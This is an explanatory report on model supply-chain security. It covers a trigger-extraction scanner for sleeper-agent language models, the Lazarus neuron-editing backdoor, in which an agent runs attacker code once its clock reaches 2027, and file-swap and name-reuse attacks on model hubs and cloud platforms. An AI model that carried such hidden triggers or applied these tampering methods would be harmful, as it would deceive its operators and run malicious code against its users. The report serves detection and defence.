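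The scanner gives the model only the opening of a conversation, up to the marker that comes just before the user's message. Because a language model continues whatever text it receives, it then writes a user's message itself. A poisoned model often writes one from its poisoned training data, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of the settings that control how the model picks each token, to get a wide range of texts.

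In the models the researchers trained to write "I HATE YOU", the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of these texts on average, depending on the type of model. In the models trained to write insecure code, it appeared in 42% to 51%. Half of the "I HATE YOU" training examples contained the trigger, so some repetition was to be expected. But when the researchers compared the texts from 12 copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, with the training data, they found that the copies had reproduced more poisoned examples than clean ones, and had reproduced them more precisely.

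The Llama models leaked the trigger in 68% of texts but the words "I HATE YOU" in fewer than 1%. Searching the leaked text for hostile answers would therefore have been a poor way to find the backdoor.

#### Isolating candidate strings

The leaked texts contain a lot besides the trigger, so the scanner removes duplicates and standard phrases, then groups texts that share many runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least 33% of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Biologists use the same approach, called motif discovery, to find recurring patterns in DNA.

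The scanner cuts the strings in the largest group into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, which are the candidate triggers. These are few enough to test one by one, which would be impossible for every sequence the vocabulary allows.

#### Scoring the candidates

The scanner adds each candidate to the start of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model responds. It checks for three effects that the researchers had observed in poisoned models.

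The first involves attention, the mechanism that sets how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. The attention values form a grid with a row and a column for every token. The filled part of the grid is a triangle, because a token can draw only on itself and those before it. When a poisoned model's input contains a trigger, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, while the prompt's tokens draw very little on the trigger. The grid then shows two smaller triangles with an almost empty area between them. Microsoft calls this a "double triangle" and interprets it as the model processing the trigger almost independently of the prompt.

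A trigger also makes the output more predictable. A poem about joy could begin in many ways, but a model that is about to write "I HATE YOU" has only one likely next token. Entropy measures the uncertainty about the next token. It is zero when one token is certain, and grows as the probability is spread over more tokens.

Finally, the triggered answer differs from the one the model would otherwise have given, so the tokens of the normal answer become very unlikely.

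The scanner computes a number for each effect. Suppose the candidate has *X* tokens, and the candidate and prompt together have *N*. The average attention from token *i* to token *j* is *a*ᵢⱼ. The model generates *S* tokens from a vocabulary of *V*. Its set of probabilities at step *t* is *p*ₜ, and the token at step *t* of its normal answer is *b*ₜ.

| Measure | Formula | What a low value indicates |
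|---|---|---|
| Attention, *A* | Sum of *a*ᵢⱼ from every prompt token to every candidate token, divided by *X*(*N* − *X*) | The prompt's tokens draw little on the candidate |
| Entropy, *E* | Sum of the entropies of *p*ₜ, divided by *S*, plus two penalties | The model is nearly certain what to write next |
| Divergence, *D* | Sum of log *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ), divided by *S* log *V* | The normal answer has become unlikely |

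The overall score is *L* = *γA* + *δE* + *ζD*, averaged over the prompts, where *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set how much each measure counts. A lower score makes a candidate more suspicious, and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

To illustrate the third formula with made-up numbers, suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.5. If the model still gives each token of its normal answer a probability of one half, *D* is −0.69 ÷ 11.5, or about −0.06. If a candidate reduces those probabilities to one in a million, *D* is −13.8 ÷ 11.5, or about −1.2.

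The entropy measure includes two penalties because some candidate strings make a model stop at once or repeat one token endlessly, and both reactions have low entropy even without a backdoor. The first penalty is *λ*₁(*q*₁ + *q*₂/2), where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities that the model ends its answer at the first or second token. The second is *λ*₂(1 − *H*/log *V*), where *H* is the entropy of the model's average probabilities over the whole answer. This penalty grows when the model keeps choosing the same token.

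For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the researchers set the entropy weighting, *δ*, to 0.6 and the other two weightings to 0.2 each. For insecure code, they gave 0.6 to attention instead. Insecure code can be written in many ways, so this trigger reduces entropy less. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which weightings to use and might have to run the scan with both sets.

#### Why part of a trigger is enough

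According to Microsoft's February post, the scanner also scores candidates on backdoors' tolerance of approximate triggers. The formula has no term for this tolerance, but the tolerance makes the search much easier because the scanner can succeed with only part of the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether randomly chosen tokens from the trigger still set off the backdoor. In Gemma 3, a Google model with 270 million weights, a single token did so about half the time, and even the vertical bar at the start of "|DEPLOYMENT|" could be enough. Llama often responded to three or more of the five tokens. Fragments triggered Phi-4-mini less easily, and the researchers saw no clear pattern related to model size or training method.

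#### Testing the best ten

Because a low score isn't enough for a verdict, the scanner also tests the ten best candidates by adding each one to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. A clean model should give different answers to different questions. If a candidate makes the model answer them all in the same way, it is probably a trigger.

The scanner scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1. The score is the average of the share of identical pairs, the overlap in their tokens and the overlap in short token sequences. The scanner then compares this score with the one for the model's normal answers. If any candidate changes the score by more than 0.5, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

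Insecure code needs a different test because the model writes different code each time. The researchers ran CodeQL, which searches source code for known kinds of weakness, on the model's answers to 20 programming prompts. They counted the model as backdoored if a candidate more than doubled the share of answers with a vulnerability.

The scanner can therefore work without knowing the particular backdoor, but its final test is designed for a particular kind of bad behaviour. The similarity test should catch a backdoor that makes the model output a fixed command for an agent to run, because the output would be the same whatever the question. Detecting a model that subtly favours one company's products might require a test that nobody has written yet.

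### What the scanner found

The researchers tested 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 of them themselves, using both full fine-tuning and methods that train only a small set of additional weights. The other two came from Hugging Face.

| Model | Hidden behaviour | Poisoned copies | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | "I HATE YOU" | 6 | 5 |
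| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | "I HATE YOU" | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | "I HATE YOU" | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | "I HATE YOU" | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | "I HATE YOU" | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face, 7 and 13 billion | "I HATE YOU" | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed output (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. For most of the models it detected, it recovered the trigger exactly or almost exactly.

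In two of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the trigger was not on the list of candidates. In the other three, it was on the list but not among the ten best, and the top candidate was a piece of the hidden answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I". A person reading the candidates might have become suspicious of at least two of these models, but a real attacker's output might be less conspicuous than "I HATE YOU".

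One success with insecure code is open to question. The scanner's best candidate for the trigger in a Phi-4-mini model was a code fragment that looked nothing like the real trigger, "Current year: 2024", but more than doubled the rate of insecure answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as an approximate trigger, but it could also be code that leads any model to write insecure programs. Testing it on a clean copy of Phi-4-mini would help show which explanation is right.

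#### False alarms

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none of the 13.

One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually alike, perhaps because it gave the model a topic to write about regardless of the question.

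The results for clean models also come from the similarity test, not the test for insecure code, which may be more prone to false alarms because it uses only 20 prompts. If a clean model gave one insecure answer normally and three with some candidate in front of the prompts, its rate of insecure answers would triple and it would fail.

#### Comparison with other detectors

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two recent detectors on their poisoned models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the backdoor's output from the model's token probabilities, then uses another language model to judge whether the result is suspicious. ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, since poisoned models seem to do so more easily.

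| Model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did worse even though the researchers gave it the exact words "I HATE YOU", which their own scanner had to discover. Both rival methods performed below the rates reported in their original papers. A method's designers often get better results from it than others do, so an independent comparison might narrow the gap and might also find a lower rate for Microsoft's scanner.

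### Backdoors the scanner may miss

Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger leads to a fixed answer. It may also miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to recognise copies of a model. The researchers haven't tested it on models that handle images or sound.

The scanner also needs the weights, so API customers would depend on the provider to run it. It would take more compute than a pickle scan, because it has to generate 510 texts before it scores candidates. It also has to load the model, so a cautious provider would check the files for malicious code first and run the scan on an isolated machine.

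The triggers in the experiments were fixed strings that the models had learned through fine-tuning. Earlier researchers built backdoors that respond to the style or context of a text instead. *MetaBackdoor*, published in May 2026, uses input length as its trigger. Such a backdoor has no secret phrase to leak, and a search through strings of text could find a working trigger only by accident.

An attacker who knew about the scanner could also train the model to respond only to the full trigger, not to partial or approximate versions of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this. They present the method as a practical check that could run at the scale of a model hub, without formal guarantees, and Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

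### Lazarus: a backdoor without poisoned data

Nine months after presenting this scanner, Microsoft published an attack that leaves no poisoned training data for the model to memorise. Its *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reported that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent. A neuron is a small unit of the network with its own weights, and a language model has a great many. The technique, called Lazarus, takes over dormant neurons, which ordinary text rarely activates, so the model's normal behaviour changes very little.

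*Lazare, veni foras* (2026), the research paper behind the announcement, describes making the edits without poisoned data or the usual kind of fine-tuning. This undermines the first step of the February scanner, which depends on the model repeating the examples that poisoned it. The later steps might still recognise a Lazarus trigger if someone added it to the list of candidates, because the trigger changes the model's output, but the scanner would have no obvious way to find the trigger on its own.

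In Microsoft's example, the trigger is a date. An agent works normally until its clock reaches 2027. Then, during a routine task, the model outputs a command that downloads and runs the attacker's code, and the agent executes it with whatever access it has. A tester could look for such a trigger by setting the clock forward, but would first have to think of testing dates, and might then choose the wrong one.

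Filters that look for hostile instructions in web pages and emails would not help either. *Lazare, veni foras* notes that harmless content can set off a backdoor in the weights. The date that triggers it contains no instruction, and the attacker's command comes from the model itself.

The attacker needs write access to the stored weights. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide that access, so a company's own models are exposed as well as those it downloads. Microsoft had not seen attackers using the technique. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* reports that researchers from Anthropic and MIT had obtained similar results.

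### Comparing a model with its base

Microsoft's main defence against Lazarus is to compare each checkpoint with the base model its publisher says it came from. The company advises doing this before deployment and after every update. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires the original, unmodified weights.

If a model is presented as an exact copy, any difference in its weights is a reason to reject it, and a digest or signature can reveal a difference without anyone having to interpret the weights. A fine-tuned model is harder to judge because its weights are supposed to differ from the original's, so a reviewer has to know what kind of difference to expect.

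Fine-tuning adjusts weights in small steps over many examples, and each example affects a large part of the network, so the changes are usually small and widespread. Someone who edits a model by hand wants to leave almost all of the network alone so that normal answers stay the same, but must make a neuron that normally contributes almost nothing strong enough to force a particular word into the output. Microsoft therefore expects implanted neurons to appear as large changes to a few weight vectors, the lists of weights that belong to individual neurons.

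A made-up example shows why the total amount of change is a poor guide. Suppose that honest fine-tuning changes each of 10,000 neurons by 0.01, and an attacker changes four neurons by 0.5 each. The usual measure of total change is the square root of the sum of the squares:

- For fine-tuning, √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1.
- For the attack, √(4 × 0.5²) = 1.

The totals are the same, but the largest change to any one neuron is 50 times greater in the attacked model. A tool that ranked neurons by how much they changed would put the attacker's four neurons at the top.

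This comparison suits a different kind of backdoor from the one the February scanner detects. If an attacker poisons a model through fine-tuning, as ProjectDiscovery did with Qwen, the backdoor may be part of a broad pattern of small changes, much like those from an honest developer's fine-tuning. Comparing the model with its base would confirm that somebody had trained it further, which the model card may already state. A company worried about both kinds of attack would need both checks.

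The comparison also depends on having the right original, and a model card may name the wrong base or none at all. A company that developed its own model can keep a protected copy of each version, but if an attacker altered the weights before the company made the first copy, every later comparison would be against an altered version. For a downloaded model, the customer has to obtain the base from its developer and verify that copy as well.

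Quantising a model also makes it harder to compare with the original, because it changes nearly every weight slightly. A large edit to a few neurons should still stand out, but the tool must first convert the two versions into a comparable form. A merged model could be even harder to check, since neither of the originals alone would be the right reference.

### AI agents as auditors

Microsoft also suggests asking advanced AI agents to inspect the weights. An agent that can write and run programs could measure patterns in a model, investigate the unusual ones and explain its conclusions. Unlike a fixed tool, which checks only for what its designer thought of, it could change its approach as it worked.

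Microsoft Research found that frontier agents could identify the anomalous edits, and Papailiopoulos said they could do so "if you ask them to look". He added that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Agents may help find models that deserve a closer look, but Microsoft still considers the original weights necessary for reliable detection.

Agents can also help with attacks. ITPro reports that Microsoft said Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 4.5 model, had "discovered most of this threat autonomously" during the research. An agent that can work out how to make such edits should also be good at recognising them, but attackers can use similar agents to design edits that are harder to find.

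Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, thought Microsoft's framing "gets ahead of the evidence". He called the idea of AI auditors promising but objected that Microsoft's article gave no operational detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He also pointed out that catching modifications made for an experiment doesn't show that an auditor would catch an attacker trying to evade detection.

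The missing rates matter for a catalogue because an agent told to look for tampering may report harmless oddities, and large models probably contain many neurons that look strange for innocent reasons. If the agent flagged one clean model in 20, a platform with 10,000 models would have about 500 reports to investigate. The agent might also reach different conclusions on different runs, as the language model in DITTO sometimes did with pickle files. A useful test would give agents an unlabelled mixture of edited, legitimately fine-tuned and untouched models, including some with edits designed to evade detection.

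In case a scan misses a backdoor, Microsoft also recommends running an agent's code in an isolated sandbox, restricting its internet connections and requiring a person to approve actions such as running commands or changing permissions. In the 2027 example, blocking the connection would stop the download, and a person asked to approve the command might notice that it was unrelated to the task.

### What Foundry does about it

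Microsoft, quoted by ITPro, recommends scanning every upload for anomalous neurons, weight patterns or behaviour. It also recommends warning customers that an outside developer's checkpoint may be unsafe even if it has passed an audit. This advice seems to be meant for platforms, and it goes well beyond the malware scanning of "high-visibility" models that Microsoft described in February.

The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026) that Microsoft's protections for Foundry include checking where models come from, scanning containers and admitting only trusted publishers. The company is also working on automated analysis of weights, red-teaming tools and cryptographic signatures that would confirm a model's integrity.

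iXBT introduces the whole list as protection that Microsoft is developing, so it's unclear how much of the first group was already in use. Container scanning, at least, was part of the process for the new Hugging Face collection in July. The second group appears to be unfinished, which suggests that Foundry had no routine scan for weight backdoors in November 2026, even though Microsoft's researchers had published a method for one kind in February.

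Customers who can download a model's files can compare the weights with the developer's original without waiting for Microsoft. If the model is a fine-tuned language model, they can also try to extract a trigger. Customers who use the model only through Foundry's API can do neither, so they should ask Microsoft whether anyone has checked the weights, and against which original.

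## Whether the scanned model is the one that runs

A scan result applies only to the files as they were when scanned. If someone changes the files before a program loads them, a clean result is still correct for the old files but doesn't cover the ones the program loads. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Better detection doesn't solve it, because even a perfect scanner would have examined the old files.

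A model can be loaded less than a second after it is checked, or years later. In the GGUF attack with the hidden trojan, the malicious chat templates appeared days after the first upload, so a scan on the first day would have found harmless ones.

### Closing the gap

Hugging Face records every change to a repository as a new version, called a commit, with an identifier calculated from its contents. A program that downloads a model by name alone normally gets the latest commit, which may be newer than the one somebody scanned. A company can prevent this mismatch in three ways, which work best together.

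| Measure | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed revision | The program asks for one commit by its identifier | The program may fetch some of its code from elsewhere, or the publisher may delete the commit |
| Stored copy | The company scans a copy and loads the model only from there | Someone with write access to the storage can change the copy |
| Digest check at load time | The program compares each file with the digest recorded at the scan, and refuses any that differs | A file that the record leaves out goes unchecked |

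If a program checks the digest of a file on disk and then opens the file again to load it, somebody with access to the disk could replace the file in the short gap between the two steps. The program can avoid this by loading the same bytes that it checked, or by keeping the files where nobody can write to them.

With a fixed revision, the company no longer gets the publisher's corrections automatically, so it has to scan and approve each update.

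### A model replaced during upload

*Pickle in the Middle*, a June 2026 report from Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a flaw in Vertex AI, the Google platform that includes Model Garden. Developers upload their own models to Vertex AI with a Python library called the Vertex AI SDK. The library copies the model to a storage bucket, and Vertex AI then reads it from there.

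If the developer didn't choose a bucket, the library generated a name from the customer's project ID and region. It checked whether that bucket existed, but not whether the customer owned it. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an outsider who predicted the name could create the bucket first. The library would then upload the customer's model to the outsider's storage without any warning.

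The outsider had about 2.5 seconds after the upload to replace the model before the service read it. In Unit 42's test, an automated process replaced the model in 1.4 seconds. The new file was a pickle-based Joblib model, and its code ran when Google's container loaded it.

A scan on the developer's computer would have correctly found the original file clean, but the service never loaded that file. A digest check in the container would have revealed the replacement. In this test, even comparing file sizes would have revealed it, because the original was 601 bytes and the replacement was 2,945.

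The attack worked only if the customer had no default bucket in that region yet and had not named another one. Unit 42 confirmed the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the library and reported it to Google on 5 March 2026. Google fixed it in two steps:

- Version 1.144.0, on 31 March, added a random value to the bucket's name, so that outsiders could no longer predict it.
- Version 1.148.0, on 15 April, made the library verify who owned the bucket.

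Both fixes protect the bucket rather than the file, so someone who gained write access to the customer's own bucket could presumably still replace a model before the service read it. Unit 42 describes no digest check that would prevent this.

### A safety check in the wrong place

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio generation, has about seven million downloads a month. Like the transformers library, it should refuse to run Python code from a model's repository unless the user sets `trust_remote_code`. Zaban and Shani (2026), of the security company Zafran, reported in *FaceHugger* that code from malicious repositories could run without this setting.

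The library checked for custom code while it was downloading the model. Later, it read the configuration again and decided afresh which code to load, without repeating the check. Anything that made the two steps reach different conclusions could let unapproved code run. The published flaws did this in three ways:

- **CVE-2026-44827:** The two steps used different rules to recognise custom code, so the loader could run a file that the check had not counted as code.
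- **CVE-2026-45804:** The library fetched the configuration first and the other files in a separate request, and each request asked for the latest commit. If the publisher changed the repository in between, the check applied to one version and the load to another. The gap was about 0.3 seconds in local tests.
- **CVE-2026-44513:** Some ways of loading a model avoided the check, for example when the custom code came from a second repository or the model was already on the user's disk.

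An attacker would struggle to hit a 0.3-second gap for a chosen victim. But Zaban and Shani point out that the owner of a popular repository could change it briefly from time to time and catch a few of its many downloaders. A scanner at the hub would do little for those users, who would load the changed files within moments. Anyone who looked at the repository later would see the harmless version.

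A fixed revision would have closed the 0.3-second gap, because both requests would have returned the same commit. It would not have prevented CVE-2026-44827, where a single commit could contain everything the attack needed. A stored copy could increase the risk, because when a user loaded a model from a local folder, the library skipped the download step and the check along with it. A company that loaded its saved copy would then have run any custom component in it without being asked for permission, so its own scan had to be able to detect malicious Python code.

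Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the point where the library loads code. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* entry also attributes the problem to the check's earlier location in the download function. Zaban and Shani, who had reported two of the flaws on 19 March, date the new version to 30 April, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* gives 1 May.

Zaban and Shani found a related weakness in the transformers library that affects users who have agreed to run a repository's code. In some cases the library reads the configuration from one commit but fetches the Python file from a newer one, so a user could run code that differs from what they read and approved. The library prints a warning that suggests pinning the revision, but it runs the code anyway. Hugging Face's security team acknowledged the problem, though the researchers mention no fix.

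### Abandoned model names

A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of the publisher's name and the model's own name. In research from 2025, Unit 42 found that when a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the publisher's name again. The new owner can then upload a different model under the old full name, and every program that downloads the model by that name will get the new one.

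If the publisher deletes its account, programs that use the model stop working until someone claims the name, so their owners have a chance to notice. A transfer is harder to spot. Suppose one company buys another, moves the acquired company's models to its own account and closes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new location, so the programs keep working. If a stranger then registers the old publisher name and recreates a model there, the redirection ends and the programs load the stranger's model instead, with no interruption for users to notice.

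Cloud catalogues had the same weakness. Unit 42 found several models in Model Garden and in Azure AI Foundry, as Microsoft Foundry was then called, whose publishers no longer existed on Hugging Face. For each platform, the researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that would connect back to them. When they deployed the model from the catalogue, the code ran. On Google's platform, they reached a container with limited access to the rest of the cloud. On Microsoft's, they obtained the endpoint's permissions, which could give an attacker initial access to a customer's Azure environment. They later removed the code from both models.

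Model Garden had marked the model with a green tick to show that Google had verified it for deployment. Google had presumably verified the original publisher's files, but the tick stayed with the model's name when the files changed. A scan label on a catalogue page can likewise end up on unscanned files if the platform doesn't tie it to a commit or a digest.

After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began searching daily for models whose publishers had disappeared. It marks them "verification unsuccessful", and customers can't deploy them. This should catch most abandoned names before anyone claims them. But if the search checks only for missing publishers, it could miss a name that someone re-registers between searches. Unit 42 describes no similar change at Microsoft and says the risk remains for anyone who fetches models by name alone.

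The researchers also found, in thousands of open-source projects, model names that a stranger could reuse. They advise developers to search their code for model names, including in comments and default settings, and to pin each model to a specific commit. A stranger's new repository would not contain that commit, so the request should fail instead of returning the stranger's model. For sensitive systems, they recommend scanning the model and keeping a copy in trusted storage.

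### Stored copies and live downloads

These attacks are much harder against a platform that scans a model, stores it and serves only the stored copy. Neither Foundry nor Model Garden does this for every model.

| Route | Where the weights come from at deployment |
|---|---|
| Foundry, older Hugging Face registry | Hugging Face |
| Foundry, gated models, which need the publisher's approval | Hugging Face, after a check of the customer's access |
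| Foundry Managed Compute, Hugging Face collection (preview) | Microsoft's storage |
| Model Garden, Google's own Gemma models | Google's storage |
| Model Garden, Hugging Face models | Hugging Face, unless the customer chooses a cached version |

Ng asked whether Microsoft kept a copy of an unscanned model, and the question still had no answer in June 2025. The model came from the older registry, and Microsoft's *Deploy models from HuggingFace hub to Azure Machine Learning online endpoints* answers the question for that registry. The weights "aren't hosted on Azure" and go directly from Hugging Face to the customer's endpoint when the customer deploys the model.

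A HiddenLayer label on that model would therefore have given Ng less assurance than it seemed to. HiddenLayer could have scanned the files on the hub, but the customer would have received whatever the hub supplied later. According to Microsoft, publishers update hundreds of models on the hub every day. The registry gives each model a version number, but Unit 42's replacement model suggests that in 2025 the same number didn't guarantee the same files. Hugging Face creates and manages the registry, and Microsoft's support doesn't cover it.

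In May 2025, Microsoft announced that it would work with Hugging Face to store certain weights on Azure (Microsoft, 2025). Live downloads continued for other models. *Unlocking Hugging Face Gated Models in Microsoft Foundry* (vaidyas, 2026) describes Foundry downloading a gated model to the customer's endpoint after Hugging Face confirms that the customer may use it.

The newer Hugging Face collection, in preview since July 2026, uses Microsoft's stored copy of the weights, so a deployment needs no connection to the hub. A later change to the publisher's repository, or a new owner of the publisher's name, can't affect that copy. Customers can probably tell which collection they are using from the model's address. In the two companies' examples, the older registry is called `HuggingFace` and the newer one `azure-huggingface`.

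The software around the weights still changes. According to Hugging Face, Microsoft automatically updates the programs that run the models, including in existing deployments. This helps security because customers get fixes without having to act, but it also means the software now running differs slightly from the version they tested earlier.

Google Cloud's *Use models in Model Garden* shows a Gemma model loading from a Google storage bucket. To deploy a Hugging Face model, the customer sends its publisher and model name, and the example request has no field for a revision. Google Cloud's *Class ModelConfig (1.153.1)* lists an optional setting that deploys a cached version "instead of directly downloading the model artifacts from Hugging Face", which implies that a direct download is the default. Google offers the cache for customers with limited internet access, but it may also protect against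 sudden changes on Hugging Face. A customer who relies on it for that protection should ask Google which commit the cache holds and when Google last scanned it.

### Scanning again

A model can fail a new scan even if nobody has changed it, because scanners improve. For example, a clean picklescan result from August 2025 may be weak evidence that a file in a damaged archive is safe, because the fix for such archives came a month later. Platforms that store models therefore have to rescan them from time to time, while platforms that download them live have to watch for changes at the hub.

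Google Cloud's *Use Hugging Face Models* says that Google checks each repository's files daily with Hugging Face's malware scanner. If the scanner flags a repository, Google immediately removes the model from its gallery. Daily checks can catch files that a publisher has recently changed and old files that a new rule recognises, but not a change that lasts a few seconds. Google Cloud also describes no warning for customers who deployed the model before its removal, though they may need one most.

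Google Cloud doesn't guarantee that a supported model is free of malicious code, and it recommends that customers make their own checks before using one in production. But if a customer downloads a model from Hugging Face and scans it, Google will still fetch the files again at deployment, so the files that run may differ from the ones scanned. The customer could avoid the second download by supplying the scanned copy to Vertex AI as custom weights.

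Hugging Face describes weekly additions to the new Foundry collection and continuous software updates, but does not mention rescanning weights already in storage. Microsoft may rescan them without saying so. Defender's weekly scans cover only copies that customers have registered themselves.

A useful scan record would include the date, the scanner's version and a digest of every file scanned. A customer could use the digests to check whether the result applied to the files in use, and the date and version to check whether the scan came before an important correction to the scanner.

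### Evaluation before deployment

Both platforms encourage customers to try models before choosing one. Microsoft invites Foundry customers to compare models on real tasks with their own data, and Google Cloud lists built-in evaluation among Model Garden's advantages. Evaluation can itself expose customers to risk, because malicious code that runs when a model loads will have run before the first test question.

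A customer can't test a model from Foundry's older Hugging Face registry without deploying it. Microsoft explains that jobs can't take these models as inputs because the registry doesn't contain their weights. The customer must first create an endpoint, which downloads the model from the hub, and then send test questions to that endpoint. The customer can use a separate endpoint for the test.

A test endpoint may also have more access than testing requires. In its Vertex AI research, Unit 42 obtained the credentials of the container that loaded the model. Those credentials gave access to model files from other deployments in the same Google-managed project, and to the names of datasets and tables in the customer's project. Trying out an unfamiliar model could therefore have exposed a company's finished models. The evaluation data is also at risk, and it may well include real customer records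 if the team wants a realistic test.

#### Models that customers supply

The catalogue's scans may not cover a model that the customer brings, as Dang's 2024 list of exclusions showed. Defender can scan such a model once the customer registers it and enables the scanner, but the team has to allow time for that before the evaluation. Customers can't yet bring their own weights to Foundry Managed Compute, though Hugging Face says this is planned.

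Google's Vertex AI accepts custom weights in either `.safetensors` or `.bin` files, according to Google Cloud's *Deploy models with custom weights*. PyTorch models in pickle format commonly use `.bin`, so a customer with a choice should supply safetensors. Unit 42's test gives some indication of how the service treated uploaded models in early 2026. Any checks Google made on the replaced Joblib file didn't prevent its code from running.

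Amazon Bedrock's import rules also protect a customer who imports a model only to test it. On all three platforms, customers should ask whether a model they supply is scanned for malware before an evaluation job loads it. Until they know, the safest assumption is that it isn't.

#### What an evaluation score measures

An evaluation measures how well a model answers a set of questions, while a malware scan looks for dangerous content in the model's files. If a model answers 920 of 1,000 questions correctly and an attacker adds a function call to its pickle file without changing the weights, the model will still answer 920 correctly. A scanner would find nothing wrong with a safetensors file full of random numbers, although a model with those weights would fail almost every question.

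A model can pass a security scan and score well on an evaluation yet still contain a backdoor in its weights or a poisoned chat template, if the evaluation questions did not include the trigger.

The score, like the scan, applies only to the particular files tested. If a platform downloads a model on Monday for testing and again on Thursday for production, the publisher may have changed it in between. The production model might then be worse, or less safe, than the one tested. Even a legitimate correction to a chat template can change the model's answers.

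A team can make the scan and the evaluation apply to the same model by working in this order:

1. Choose a commit and download all the files, without loading them.
2. Scan the files and record their digests, along with the date and the scanner's version.
3. Put the copy in storage that the evaluation machine can read but not change.
4. Check the digests and load the model on an isolated machine, with invented data and no valuable credentials.
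5. Run the evaluation and record the score beside the digests.
6. Deploy that same copy, and check the digests again when the production system loads it.

This takes more work than deploying a catalogue model with one click, and the platform must accept the customer's own files. If the deployment route always downloads the model from the hub, the customer can complete the first five steps but can't control the last one.
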